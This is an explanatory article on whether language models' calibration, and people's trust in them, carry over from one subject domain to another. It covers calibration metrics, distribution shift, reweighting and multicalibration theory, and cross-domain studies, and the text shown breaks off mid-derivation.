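# Task-specific confidence: whether calibration and trust carry over from one domain to another

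## What calibration and trust mean, and why both refer to a task

A large language model can state the probability, from 0 to 100%, that its answer is right. Researchers call this the model's confidence. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration always refers to a particular set of questions, and a model that is calibrated on medical questions may not be calibrated on legal ones. Trust is similarly limited, because a person who has watched a system succeed at one task has good evidence about that task but much weaker evidence about others.

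Suppose a hospital pharmacist spends two weeks asking an assistant about drug interactions, and it states a percentage with each answer. She checks every answer in a reference work. Nine in ten of the answers at around 90% are right, and the ones at 60% are wrong often enough that she learns to double-check them. In the third week she asks whether the pharmacy's contract with a supplier allows early termination, and the assistant again answers with 90%. She has no reference work to check this answer against. Whether she should act on it depends on whether the assistant's 90% answers are right as often in contract law as in pharmacology, which she hasn't tested directly.

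### Where a model's confidence comes from

The percentage on the pharmacist's screen is verbalized confidence, which the model writes in digits or words, just as it writes the answer. Researchers also compute confidence in ways that the user never sees.

One of these uses token probabilities. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every candidate for the next token. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. The score measures how likely the wording is, which is related to, but not the same as, the chance that the answer is true.

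A researcher can also estimate confidence by asking the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counting how many replies contain the same answer. If seven of the ten agree, the confidence is 0.7. This takes ten times as much computation as asking once.

A classifier can also read the model's internal states. While a model processes text, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers, the hidden state **h**. The linear probe in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) turns that list into a probability:

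P(right | **h**) = σ(**w** · **h** + b)

Here σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the researchers fit the weights **w** and the constant b on answers already known to be right or wrong. A probe therefore initially depends on the questions those answers came from.

Which confidence-estimation methods a user can apply depends on their access to the model. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods, of which 10 use token probabilities, 13 use consistency across samples and four use verbalized confidence. Sixteen of the 27 need the model's internal quantities, which developers of closed models generally don't release.

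These figures do not all measure the same underlying quantity, at least in the small models on which researchers have compared them closely. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, for verbalized confidence in several formats. Confidence given as a number from 0 to 100 barely correlated (0.13) with confidence given as one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". The models could also answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. Under that rule, passing gives a better expected score only when the chance of being right is below two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or higher.

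Token probabilities also depend on the prompt. Kim and Kang tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. Average token confidence was 0.15 when the answer followed the question alone and 0.73 when it followed the original prompt, which asked for a guess and a probability. Describing "the model's confidence" without specifying the signal and the prompt is therefore incomplete.

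### Measuring confidence against accuracy

Let qᵢ be the confidence in answer i, from 0 to 1, let aᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let N be the number of answers.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, usually ten of equal width. In each bin m it takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and it weights the gap by the number of answers nₘ in the bin:

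ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

ECE does not show the direction of the error. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measures direction with overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (qᵢ − aᵢ)²

If an answer has a true probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Lower scores are better, so the model does best on average when it states the true probability, q = p. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) built a training method on this property in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

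Discrimination is how well the confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

AUROC = P(q of right > q of wrong) + ½ × P(q of right = q of wrong)

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

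A model answers ten questions and gets six right. It gives five answers 90% confidence, of which four are right, and the other five 60% confidence, of which two are right. Accuracy in the upper bin is 80%, which differs from the stated confidence by 0.1. In the lower bin it is 40%, a gap of 0.2. Each bin holds half of the answers, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. For the Brier score, the squared errors in the upper bin are four of 0.1² and one of 0.9², which total 0.85. Those in the lower bin are two of 0.4² and three of 0.6², which total 1.40. Dividing the sum of both bins by ten gives a Brier score of 0.225. Two other ways of assigning confidence to the same ten answers show how much the two measures can differ.

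| Confidence attached to ten answers, six right | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 90% (four right), five at 60% (two right) | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| All ten at 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| The six right at 95%, the four wrong at 85% | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1 |

A model that gives 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated on this set, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. The pattern in the last row has the worst ECE and Brier score, yet a user who learned that 85% means "wrong" could sort the answers perfectly. Relabelling the numbers would fix that pattern, but it can't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones when they all have the same number.

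Real signals come close to both extremes. Damani and colleagues used several methods to assign confidence to one model's answers to multi-step questions, 63% of which it answered correctly. Answer-token probability had an AUROC of 0.72 but an ECE of 0.36. The ECE was high because the model had usually settled on an answer in its written reasoning before the answer's tokens began, which pushed their probability up. A linear probe on the same answers had an ECE of 0.10 but an AUROC of 0.55, little better than chance. Its Brier score was 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.23 that stating 63% for every question would have scored.

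The Brier score mixes the two qualities, and a standard decomposition takes them apart:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared calibration gap, resolution is the spread of the bins' accuracy around overall accuracy, and uncertainty is accuracy × (1 − accuracy). For the first row of the table, the Brier score is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225. Ghosh and colleagues applied this decomposition to 842 questions, after fitting each signal to answers of known correctness. Verbalized confidence had about half the ECE of sampling agreement (0.037 against 0.070) but also half the resolution, so its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147). The uncertainty term depends only on accuracy, so a better Brier score in a new domain may mean only that its questions are easier. For example, a constant, uninformative confidence that matches average accuracy scores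 0.24 where 60% of answers are right and 0.05 where 95% are.

### Four changes that pass for "a new domain"

The pharmacist changed the subject of her questions, but people often use "new domain" for other kinds of change too. Here, *domain* means a set of questions that share subject matter, such as law or chemistry, and *task* means what the model has to do with the questions, including the form of the answer. The source domain is the one in which someone measured or corrected the model's confidence, and the target domain is the one in which someone will use that confidence.

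Question sets that differ only in subject are hard to find. *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) tests models on medical and legal multiple-choice questions, but the medical questions have six options, including "don't know", and some of the legal ones are yes-or-no questions.

Difficulty can change while the subject stays the same, as when the pharmacist moves from common drug pairs to rare ones. Michael and colleagues isolated this effect with a test called LifeEval. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, estimates the age at death, and gives the probability that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probability comes from US life tables. Changing the window, the minimum age or the sex makes the question harder or easier without changing its subject or form. Across 11 models,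 most of them from 2024 and 2025, average confidence changed with difficulty, but too little. It was 34.2% for the one-year window, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year window, where the true probability was 92.0%. Stated confidence correlated with the true probability at 0.94 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and at 0.48 for the other six.

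Answer format can affect calibration even when the knowledge required is the same. "Name a drug that interacts with warfarin" has many right answers, and a model that can give several will spread its probability over them. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) reports that, as a result, estimated confidence falls as the number of correct answers per question grows, even though accuracy rises. In the experiments of *CritiCal* (2025), models were better calibrated on open-ended questions when they rated how uncertain the question was as a whole, and on multiple-choice questions when they rated their confidence in their specific answer.

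The last thing that can change is the kind of task. Instead of asking for an answer, the pharmacist might paste in a colleague's answer for the assistant to check. Kim and Kang tested something similar by giving models answers to rate. The models gave the correct reference answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer to the same question, and in 46% of pairs they gave both exactly the same confidence. Steyvers and colleagues use another task, in which the model sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to get right.

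Published comparisons tend to make several of these changes at once. Michael and colleagues found most models underconfident on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions, and overconfident on HaluEval, where the model judges whether a ready-made answer is correct. The two sets differ in subject, format and task, so the contrast cannot show that science is the domain where models are underconfident. Claims that calibration "fails to transfer" need to be checked for the same problem.

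### Trust in a system to do something

Philosophers have long noticed that trust, too, refers to a task. Russell Hardin wrote in 2002 that "trust is generally a three-part relation: A trusts B to do X", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* follows him, adding a variant in which A trusts B in a domain D. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* traces the distinction between three-part trust and plain "A trusts B" to H. J. N. Horsburgh in 1960. It gives the example of a neighbour you trust to water your plants but not to look after your daughter.

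Not everyone accepts that trusting someone with a task is the basic form of trust. Paul Faulkner points to infants, who trust their mothers without any particular task in mind. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton add that hardly anyone would analyse love as loving someone *for* something, and they suggest that trust may be similar. These objections have force for close relationships, but much less for a pharmacist whose trust in an assistant rests on two weeks of checked answers about drugs. If she goes from "I trust it on interactions" to "I trust it", she drops the task that her evidence was about.

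Whether anyone can trust software at all is a separate dispute. Many philosophers hold that trust, unlike mere reliance, leaves a person open to betrayal, and an object such as a shelf can't betray anyone. Faulkner allows a thinner, predictive trust, which is reliance together with the belief that the other party will do what it is relied on to do. Research on people and machines uses something close to this thin sense but separates the belief from the action. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, an early 2000s review of work on systems such as autopilots and factory controllers, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. For AI assistants, trust is a person's belief that the system will do a given task well, and reliance is acting on its output.

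Trust and reliance often go together, but each can occur without the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. A pharmacist may doubt an answer about a contract but act on it anyway because the notice period ends tonight. Researchers therefore can't determine whether people trust a system by recording only what they do.

Lee and See describe trust in a machine as having high functional specificity when it follows the capability of each function, and low specificity when one overall level of trust covers the whole system. They use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the system can do. Low specificity makes overtrust more likely when a system performs one function well and another badly. A chat assistant presents the same text box for every function, so its interface does not help users tell those functions apart.

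Two things can therefore go wrong when the pharmacist turns to contracts. The assistant may no longer be right nine times in ten when it reports 90% confidence, and she may trust it as much as before anyway, since people do carry beliefs about a system from one task to the next. She may then terminate a contract that she had no right to terminate. If the assistant is still well calibrated but she doesn't trust it on contracts, she wastes an afternoon checking sound answers. The questions are whether a model's confidence stays calibrated in a new domain, and whether people keep trusting the model there when they should not.

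## Why calibration in one domain does not guarantee it in another

Written as a formula, the definition of calibration shows why it always refers to a particular set of questions. At every confidence level s,

E[correct | confidence = s] = s

Here *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and E is the expected value, which in this case is the share of right answers among all questions that receive confidence s. That share depends on how often each sort of question comes up, so the formula is incomplete until someone specifies the distribution P from which the questions come. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, therefore write P into the definition:

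Eₚ[correct | confidence = s] = s

### A worked example with law and chemistry

Suppose a model gives every answer 80% confidence, and is right on 90% of law questions and 70% of chemistry questions. On a test with equal numbers of each, it is right 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 80% of the time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though its accuracy isn't 80% in either subject. If chemistry makes up a share c of the questions, accuracy is 0.9 − 0.2c, while confidence stays at 80%.

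| Share of chemistry questions | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 90% | 0.10 |
| Half | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Nine in ten | 80% | 72% | 0.08 |
| All | 80% | 70% | 0.10 |

The model is the same in every row. A developer who tests on the even mix and a laboratory that asks mostly about chemistry would measure different calibration errors, and both measurements would be correct. A larger test with the same even mix would not reveal the miscalibration in either subject, because underconfidence in law would still cancel overconfidence in chemistry.

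Errors can cancel out in the same way within a single subject. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) used a separate predictor to estimate the probability that each of a model's answers was right. For computer-security answers with estimates of 70–80%, the average estimate was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were right. Where the model's written reasoning considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest, yet the average estimates for the two groups were nearly identical (75.6% and 76.4%). Based on these figures, about two in five answers were in the less accurate group. Someone whose security questions mostly have several plausible answers would therefore see accuracy much closer to 50% than to 75%.

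### When calibration does carry over

Calibration carries over from a source domain to a target domain if accuracy at each confidence level is the same in both:

E[correct | confidence = s] in the source = E[correct | confidence = s] in the target, for every s

In an example from Wald and colleagues, a classifier gives some patients at two hospitals a 0.9 probability of illness. Of these patients, 85% are ill at one hospital and 95% at the other. If the hospitals have equal numbers of such patients, 0.9 is correct for the pooled group but too high for the first hospital and too low for the second.

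A recalibration map is a function that turns raw confidence into corrected confidence. If answers given with 80% confidence are right 65% of the time in both law and chemistry, one map can replace 80% with 65% in both. Wald and colleagues prove that such a map exists whenever accuracy at each confidence level is the same across the domains. If accuracy differs, no function of confidence alone can be right in both.

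A model's overall accuracy can fall in a new domain while the model stays calibrated. Suppose its 90% and 60% answers are right 90% and 60% of the time in both domains. If it assigns 90% confidence to half its answers in the source domain and 60% to the rest, its accuracy there is 75%. If it assigns 90% to only a tenth of its answers in the target domain and 60% to the rest, its accuracy drops to 63%, but it is still perfectly calibrated. Harder questions cause miscalibration only when confidence falls less than accuracy does, as happened in Michael and colleagues' life-expectancy test.

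A model can be equally accurate in two domains but calibrated in only one. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, construct a case in which a model gives half its answers 25% confidence and the other half 75%. In the source domain, the model is calibrated and its overall accuracy is 50%. In the target domain, the answers given 25% confidence are right 75% of the time, and those given 75% confidence are right 25% of the time. Overall accuracy and the distribution of confidence are unchanged, but confidence now differs from accuracy by 50 percentage points at both levels.

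### Changed questions and changed correctness

Let r(x) be the chance that the model's answer to question x is right. Accuracy at a confidence level is then a weighted average:

accuracy at s = Σₓ (share of x among questions with confidence s) × r(x)

Under covariate shift, the mix of questions changes but r(x) stays the same for each question, as in the law and chemistry example. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, built an artificial example in which a classifier sorts points into positive and negative. After they calibrated it on source data, 70–80% of the source points in its 0.7–0.8 band were positive, as they should be. In the target data, nearly all the points in that band were positive, although the chance of a positive at any given location had not changed.

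A model would stay calibrated under any covariate shift if its confidence on each question x equaled r(x), its exact chance of being right on that question. Every question at confidence s would then have r(x) = s, so the average would stay at s however the mix of questions changed. Calibration is a much weaker condition, since it only requires r(x) to average s across the questions at confidence s.

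Under concept shift, r(x) itself changes. If a pharmacist asks how much notice a supplier contract requires but doesn't name the country, the same answer could be right under one legal system and wrong under another. If the question had included the country, only the mix of questions would have changed. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, attribute much concept shift to missing variables like this one, along with confounding and spurious correlation. A revised dosing guideline would also change which answers are right.

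The distinction is hardest to apply when the subject changes completely. Hardly any question about drug interactions is also about contracts, so nobody can compare r(x) for the same x in both domains. The claim that only the questions changed is then an assumption that data cannot test.

Researchers documented the problem before large language models were in wide use. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained classifiers on images, newsgroup posts and online advertisements, then altered the test data. For images they used 80 distortions, with 16 types at five strengths each. Calibration worsened as the distortions grew, even for classifiers that were well calibrated on undistorted images after temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence with a single parameter. On advertising data with randomly replaced categories, temperature scaling gave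 a worse Brier score than no correction. Averaging ten separately trained networks performed best in most tests, but its calibration also worsened.

Ovadia and colleagues trained text classifiers on posts from ten newsgroups and tested them on posts from ten others. No available label was right for the new posts, so a good classifier should have become less certain. Only the averaged networks did so consistently. Corrections fitted on clean data still work poorly in newer image models. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of models for geospatial images, temperature scaling left ECE under heavy cloud practically unchanged, at 0.403 compared with 0.400 without it.

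### Reweighting the source data

If only the mix of questions has changed, source data can stand in for target data after reweighting. The weight of a question is its density ratio:

w(x) = how common x is in the target / how common x is in the source

Pampari and Ermon prove that, under covariate shift, the average loss in the target domain equals the average loss in the source domain when each source loss is multiplied by a weight, w(x). The loss can be the Brier score or any other measure that a recalibration method minimises. Computing the weights requires a sample of target questions, but not their correct answers.

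Suppose a model takes a source test with 50 law questions and 50 chemistry questions, and answers 45 of the law questions and 35 of the chemistry questions correctly. In the target, nine questions in ten are about chemistry and the rest are about law. Each law question therefore gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and each chemistry question gets 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. The weighted number of correct answers is 45 × 0.2 + 35 × 1.8 = 72 out of a total weight of 100, so the model's true accuracy on the new mix is 72%.

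Real questions can rarely be described so simply, so analysts usually train a classifier to tell source questions from target questions and convert its output into a ratio. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and gives question x a probability c(x) of being a target question, the weight is c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

The method requires r(x) to be the same in both domains and every kind of target question to appear in the source. If the source has no chemistry questions, calculating the weight for chemistry means dividing by zero. Having only a few is nearly as bad. If two of 100 source questions concern chemistry, each gets a weight of 45, and those two answers make up nine tenths of the estimate. The effective sample size, a common diagnostic calculated as (Σw)² / Σw², is about 2.5 here, so the 100 questions provide about as much information as two or three equally weighted ones.

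Afrin and Shihab tested both requirements on language models that state the probability that another model's answer is correct. They first fitted a two-parameter recalibration map, with and without weights, on constructed shifts for which they knew the truth. They then took maps fitted on one set of real tasks and applied them to another, using eight sets that included school mathematics, programming and summarization. The table gives average Brier scores in the target domain.

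| Change from source to target | No weights | Estimated weights | True weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong covariate shift, constructed | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift, constructed | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Concept shift, constructed | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real change of task | 0.362 | 0.362 | Unknown |

Weighting worked where theory predicts it should, but had no effect under concept shift or real changes of task. When the task changed, a classifier using the words of the questions typically separated source from target perfectly (median AUROC of 1.0). Every source question then looked about equally unlike the target, so the weights were almost uniform after rescaling. Afrin and Shihab conclude that the domains did not overlap as measured by those words, but leave open whether another way of describing the questions would show some overlap.

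Describing questions more coarsely can create overlap between domains. Pampari and Ermon estimate the ratio from features that a network has learned to make similar in both domains. A contract question and a drug question may match on length, number of reasoning steps and rarity of terms. But the method then relies on a stronger assumption than before, namely that questions with the same features are equally likely to be answered correctly in both subjects.

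### Calibrating in several domains at once

Reweighting needs a sample of questions from the target domain. Developers who don't know where people will use a model can instead require calibration in each of several training domains. A model that meets this requirement is also calibrated on any mixture of those domains, because if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time in both law and chemistry, they are right 80% of the time in any mix of the two. The model in the worked example would have to state 90% in law and 70% in chemistry, and the errors in the table would disappear.

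Calibration is harder to preserve in an entirely new domain. Wald and colleagues attribute failures there to spurious features, whose link with the outcome varies from place to place. In a lung-cancer classifier, signs of infection on a chest X-ray mean much the same in every hospital, but marks that technicians put on the image may correlate with cancer in one hospital and not in another. A classifier that uses those marks will be miscalibrated wherever marking practices differ.

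Their main theorem shows when calibration across enough domains removes this dependence in a linear classifier whose features follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. If there are d spurious features and the classifier is calibrated in more than 2d training domains that differ enough from one another, its weights on all the spurious features must be zero. Each domain links the marks to the illness differently and so adds a constraint on the weights, and with enough domains only zero satisfies every constraint. The classifier is then calibrated in every other domain that follows the same model.

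With ten spurious features, that means at least 21 domains. The proof also assumes that a domain affects the outcome only through the observed features, which isn't true in the contract question, where the country is unnamed. Language models aren't linear classifiers, and nobody knows how many spurious features their confidence depends on, so the theorem can't be used to calculate how many domains they would need. It still gives a reason to prefer a model calibrated in each of twenty varied subjects to one calibrated only on their average.

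### Multicalibration

Subjects are only one way to divide questions. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. For each group G and each confidence level s that is common enough in G to measure,

| E[correct | confidence = s, x in G] − s | ≤ α

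where α is a small tolerance. Groups may overlap, so a question can count as chemistry, as long and as involving a calculation all at once. The idea comes from research on fairness. A lender that assigns everyone in a poor district the district's average chance of repaying a loan is calibrated for the district, but it underrates the residents who would repay.

The basic algorithm starts with any predictor and looks for a group and a confidence level at which confidence differs from accuracy. It replaces the confidence there with the observed accuracy and repeats this until no large gap remains. In the law and chemistry example, two corrections change the confidence from 80% to 90% for law and to 70% for chemistry. Each correction lowers the Brier score by the share of answers affected times the squared gap, which here is 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. The two corrections together lower the score from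 0.16 to 0.15. Since the Brier score cannot go below zero, the algorithm can make only a limited number of sizeable corrections before it stops.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated on every group in any collection of sufficiently large groups, and that this need not reduce accuracy. The labelled data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it grows steeply as the groups or the allowed calibration error get smaller. Calibrating on every conceivable group is infeasible, because a group can consist of a single question, and calibration on it would require knowing the exact chance of a right answer.

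In 2022, Kim, Kern and colleagues, in *Universal adaptability*, connected multicalibration to new domains. They replaced yes-or-no groups with functions that give each question a weight. When the function is the density ratio w(x), covariate shift implies

average of w(x) × (correct − confidence) in the source = average of (correct − confidence) in the target

If the left side is near zero for every weight function in a collection, the predictor therefore has the right average confidence in every target domain whose density ratio belongs to that collection. Fitting the predictor requires no data from those domains. Kim and colleagues prove that its error in estimating the target average exceeds the error from reweighting by at most α plus a term for how poorly the collection fits the actual shift.

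Their main theorem covers only the average. A model that gives half its chemistry answers 90% confidence and the other half 50% would satisfy it if 70% of the answers at each level were right, even though neither confidence level would be calibrated. Calibration at each level requires the full definition, which also conditions on confidence. Using that definition, Wu and colleagues state that a predictor stays calibrated in the target domain if its weight functions include the density ratio. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) extends this result to density ratios that the weight functions only approximate, with an error bound that grows with the distance between the true ratio and the closest weight function.

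The bound also weakens for domains that were rare in the source. Ye and Li measure the tolerance α over the whole source population. If the target consists of one source group, their bound on the average error is α divided by that group's share of the source. With α = 0.01, the average error is at most 0.02 for a subject that supplied half the source questions. For a subject that supplied 2%, the limit is 0.5, which allows very large errors.

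Kim and colleagues used survey data to show that a predictor's error in a new population can depend on the functions used to search for its errors. From the same 31,319 online interviews, they built two predictors of voting in the 2014 US midterm election that differed only in those functions. They then constructed target populations that differed more and more from the source. Overall error remained low when they had searched with linear functions. With decision trees, it remained low for shifts that a decision tree could describe but became considerable for shifts that followed a smooth logistic curve.

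### Domains that the groups do not describe

Multicalibration guarantees nothing about a question outside every group. Fedorova and colleagues give an example with three inputs, of which only the first two belong to a group. The predictor gives the third a probability of 20% when the true probability is 60%. The algorithm can fully correct the first two predictions, but it only adjusts predictions for inputs in a group, so the third stays at 20%. Likewise, a predictor multicalibrated on drug interactions, dosing and side effects may not be calibrated when the pharmacist asks about a contract.

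Afrin and Shihab give a short proof that a better algorithm cannot close this gap. Suppose the algorithm cannot distinguish the target questions from one another. In one world the answers are right with probability 1/4, and in another with probability 3/4. The source data and the unlabelled target questions are identical in both worlds, so the algorithm must output the same confidence q in both. Its errors are |q − 1/4| and |q − 3/4|, and since the two probabilities differ by 1/2, at least one error is 1/4 or more. Choosing q = 1/2 minimizes the larger error, but it is still off by 25 percentage points in both worlds.

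The argument applies to reweighting, multi-domain calibration and multicalibration. Each gets its guarantee by assuming something that rules out one of the worlds, such as an unchanged r(x) or a density ratio within the chosen collection, so the guarantee depends on how well that assumption holds.

Groups that cut across subjects make the assumption more plausible. Fedorova and colleagues grouped answers by features of their written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. Corrections fitted to these groups alone, without topic labels, improved calibration across topics. Answers to contract questions would also fall into such groups. But the fitting and test answers came from the same benchmarks, and answers whose reasoning revises an earlier claim could still be 80% accurate in pharmacology and 50% accurate in contract law.

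Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to concept shift by letting the weight functions depend on the outcome as well as the question. If these functions include the density ratios of all the target domains, hardly any relabelling of the predictor's confidence levels can improve it in any of them. It still can't be the best predictor for every domain if the same question has a different chance of a right answer in each. There may also be no suitable predictor except trivial ones. For example, if the outcome itself is one of the weight functions, the predictor has to foresee every outcome perfectly. The density ratios also involve outcomes, so estimating them requires labelled data from several domains or a justified assumption about how the domains differ.

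Checking answers from the target domain can distinguish between Afrin and Shihab's two worlds, which unlabelled questions cannot do. Someone who checks 11 independent answers and goes by the majority would pick the wrong world only about 3% of the time.

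## How the quality of confidence differs between domains

In theory, a model's confidence can be good in one subject and poor in another, but the size of the differences has to be measured. Researchers do this by asking released models for their confidence, without recalibration or added training, and scoring the replies separately for each domain.

### Thirty-three models on one exam

In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) compared 33 models from eight families in March and April 2026. The questions came from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Cacioli sorted 56 subjects into six groups and drew 250 questions from each group. The models gave a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, without being prompted to reason first. Cacioli scored their confidence by AUROC within each group, so the results measure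 discrimination, not calibration.

| Group of subjects | Mean AUROC | Models that did best here | Models that did worst here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities and comprehension | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

When Cacioli resampled the questions 500 times, the applied group (subjects such as law, medicine and accounting) ranked first every time. Formal reasoning ranked in the bottom two in 93% of the resamples, and natural science did in 92%. After correction for testing 15 pairs of groups, the applied group still beat every other group except factual recall, and no other pair differed reliably.

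Difficulty doesn't explain this order in any simple way. The models were least accurate on the applied questions (82.8%) and most accurate on the humanities (92.2%), but within models, a group's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with its AUROC (0.01). Cacioli suggests that a question about law or medicine often depends on one fact, which a model either has or lacks, while plausible steps on a formal problem can lead to a wrong answer. This is a hypothesis, since the study did not examine the models' internal states.

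We can infer little about any single model from the averages. Cacioli randomly split the questions into halves and computed each model's six scores on both. The median correlation between a model's two sets of scores was only 0.16, although the models' overall AUROCs correlated at 0.87 between halves. A law firm that chose a model for its score on the applied group would be relying largely on noise.

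The main reason is that AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, and strong models get few MMLU questions wrong. The 198 combinations of model and group have a median of 20 errors, and 28 of them have fewer than ten.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485, slightly below chance, on natural science, a difference hidden by its overall figure of 0.712. But the run stopped after 981 questions, and the science figure rests on seven wrong answers among 171. Cacioli gives it a 95% interval of 0.470 to 0.497 and concludes that the contrast with applied questions is not sampling noise. That interval is misleadingly narrow. An AUROC of 0.485 would result if all seven wrong answers and 159 of the 164 right ones had the same top confidence, and the other five right answers had less. In that case, resampling the wrong answers would always produce errors with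 the same confidence, so the interval would be narrow however few errors there were. One more error with low confidence would raise the score to about 0.55.

The subject groups are loose categories. Across models, the AUROCs of two subjects correlated no more strongly when the subjects shared a group, as physics and biology share "natural science", than when they didn't (0.173 on average in both cases). Individual applied subjects also didn't rank significantly above individual formal and scientific ones.

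Version 2 withdraws the first version's finding that OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B had erratic confidence, with an AUROC of 0.530. It also withdraws an inference from that finding, that training matters more than model size. For 980 of the 1,500 questions, the model's output contained no readable confidence, and Cacioli's software had filled in a confidence of 50 each time. On the 518 usable answers, the model's AUROC was 0.800.

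*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) suggests that the order of subjects may not hold outside MMLU. Kale tested two of the same models on trivia and on mathematics questions from an online forum. The models wrote free-form answers with their reasoning, then rated those answers in response to a separate prompt.

| AUROC | Factual recall, MMLU | Formal reasoning, MMLU | Trivia, free answers | Mathematics, free answers |
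|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The order reverses for GPT-5.4. Written reasoning may give a model more evidence for judging a mathematical answer, and Kale's 450-token limit may also have cut some solutions short, leaving errors that were easy to spot. Either way, GPT-5.4's confidence judgments in mathematics are weak on one test but not on the other.

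### Hard tests and easy tests

AUROC doesn't measure whether confidence is too high or too low. Michael and colleagues measured this in a preregistered study, with their main analyses fixed in advance. The 11 models they tested stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, but the direction of the error depended on the test. Most models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and nearly all were underconfident on SciQ's science questions and on reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test.

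Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s. Michael and colleagues present it as a new finding for AI, but *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) had already reported it for three older models. Those models' confidence varied even less with difficulty than people's does.

The LSAT results help separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject, because the same 86 puzzles were hard for some models and easy for others. GPT-4o answered 36% of them correctly with an average confidence of 86%, and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 45% correctly with an average confidence of 71%. OpenAI's o3 answered 97% correctly, but its average confidence was only 82%. Since the subject and format were the same for every model, a model's overconfidence on these puzzles reflects how hard the puzzles are for that model at least as much as it reflects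 the subject of logic.

A little algebra shows how difficulty alone can produce the whole pattern. Suppose a model's confidence depends on its true chance p of being right, and on nothing else:

confidence = a + b × p

overconfidence = confidence − p = a − (1 − b) × p

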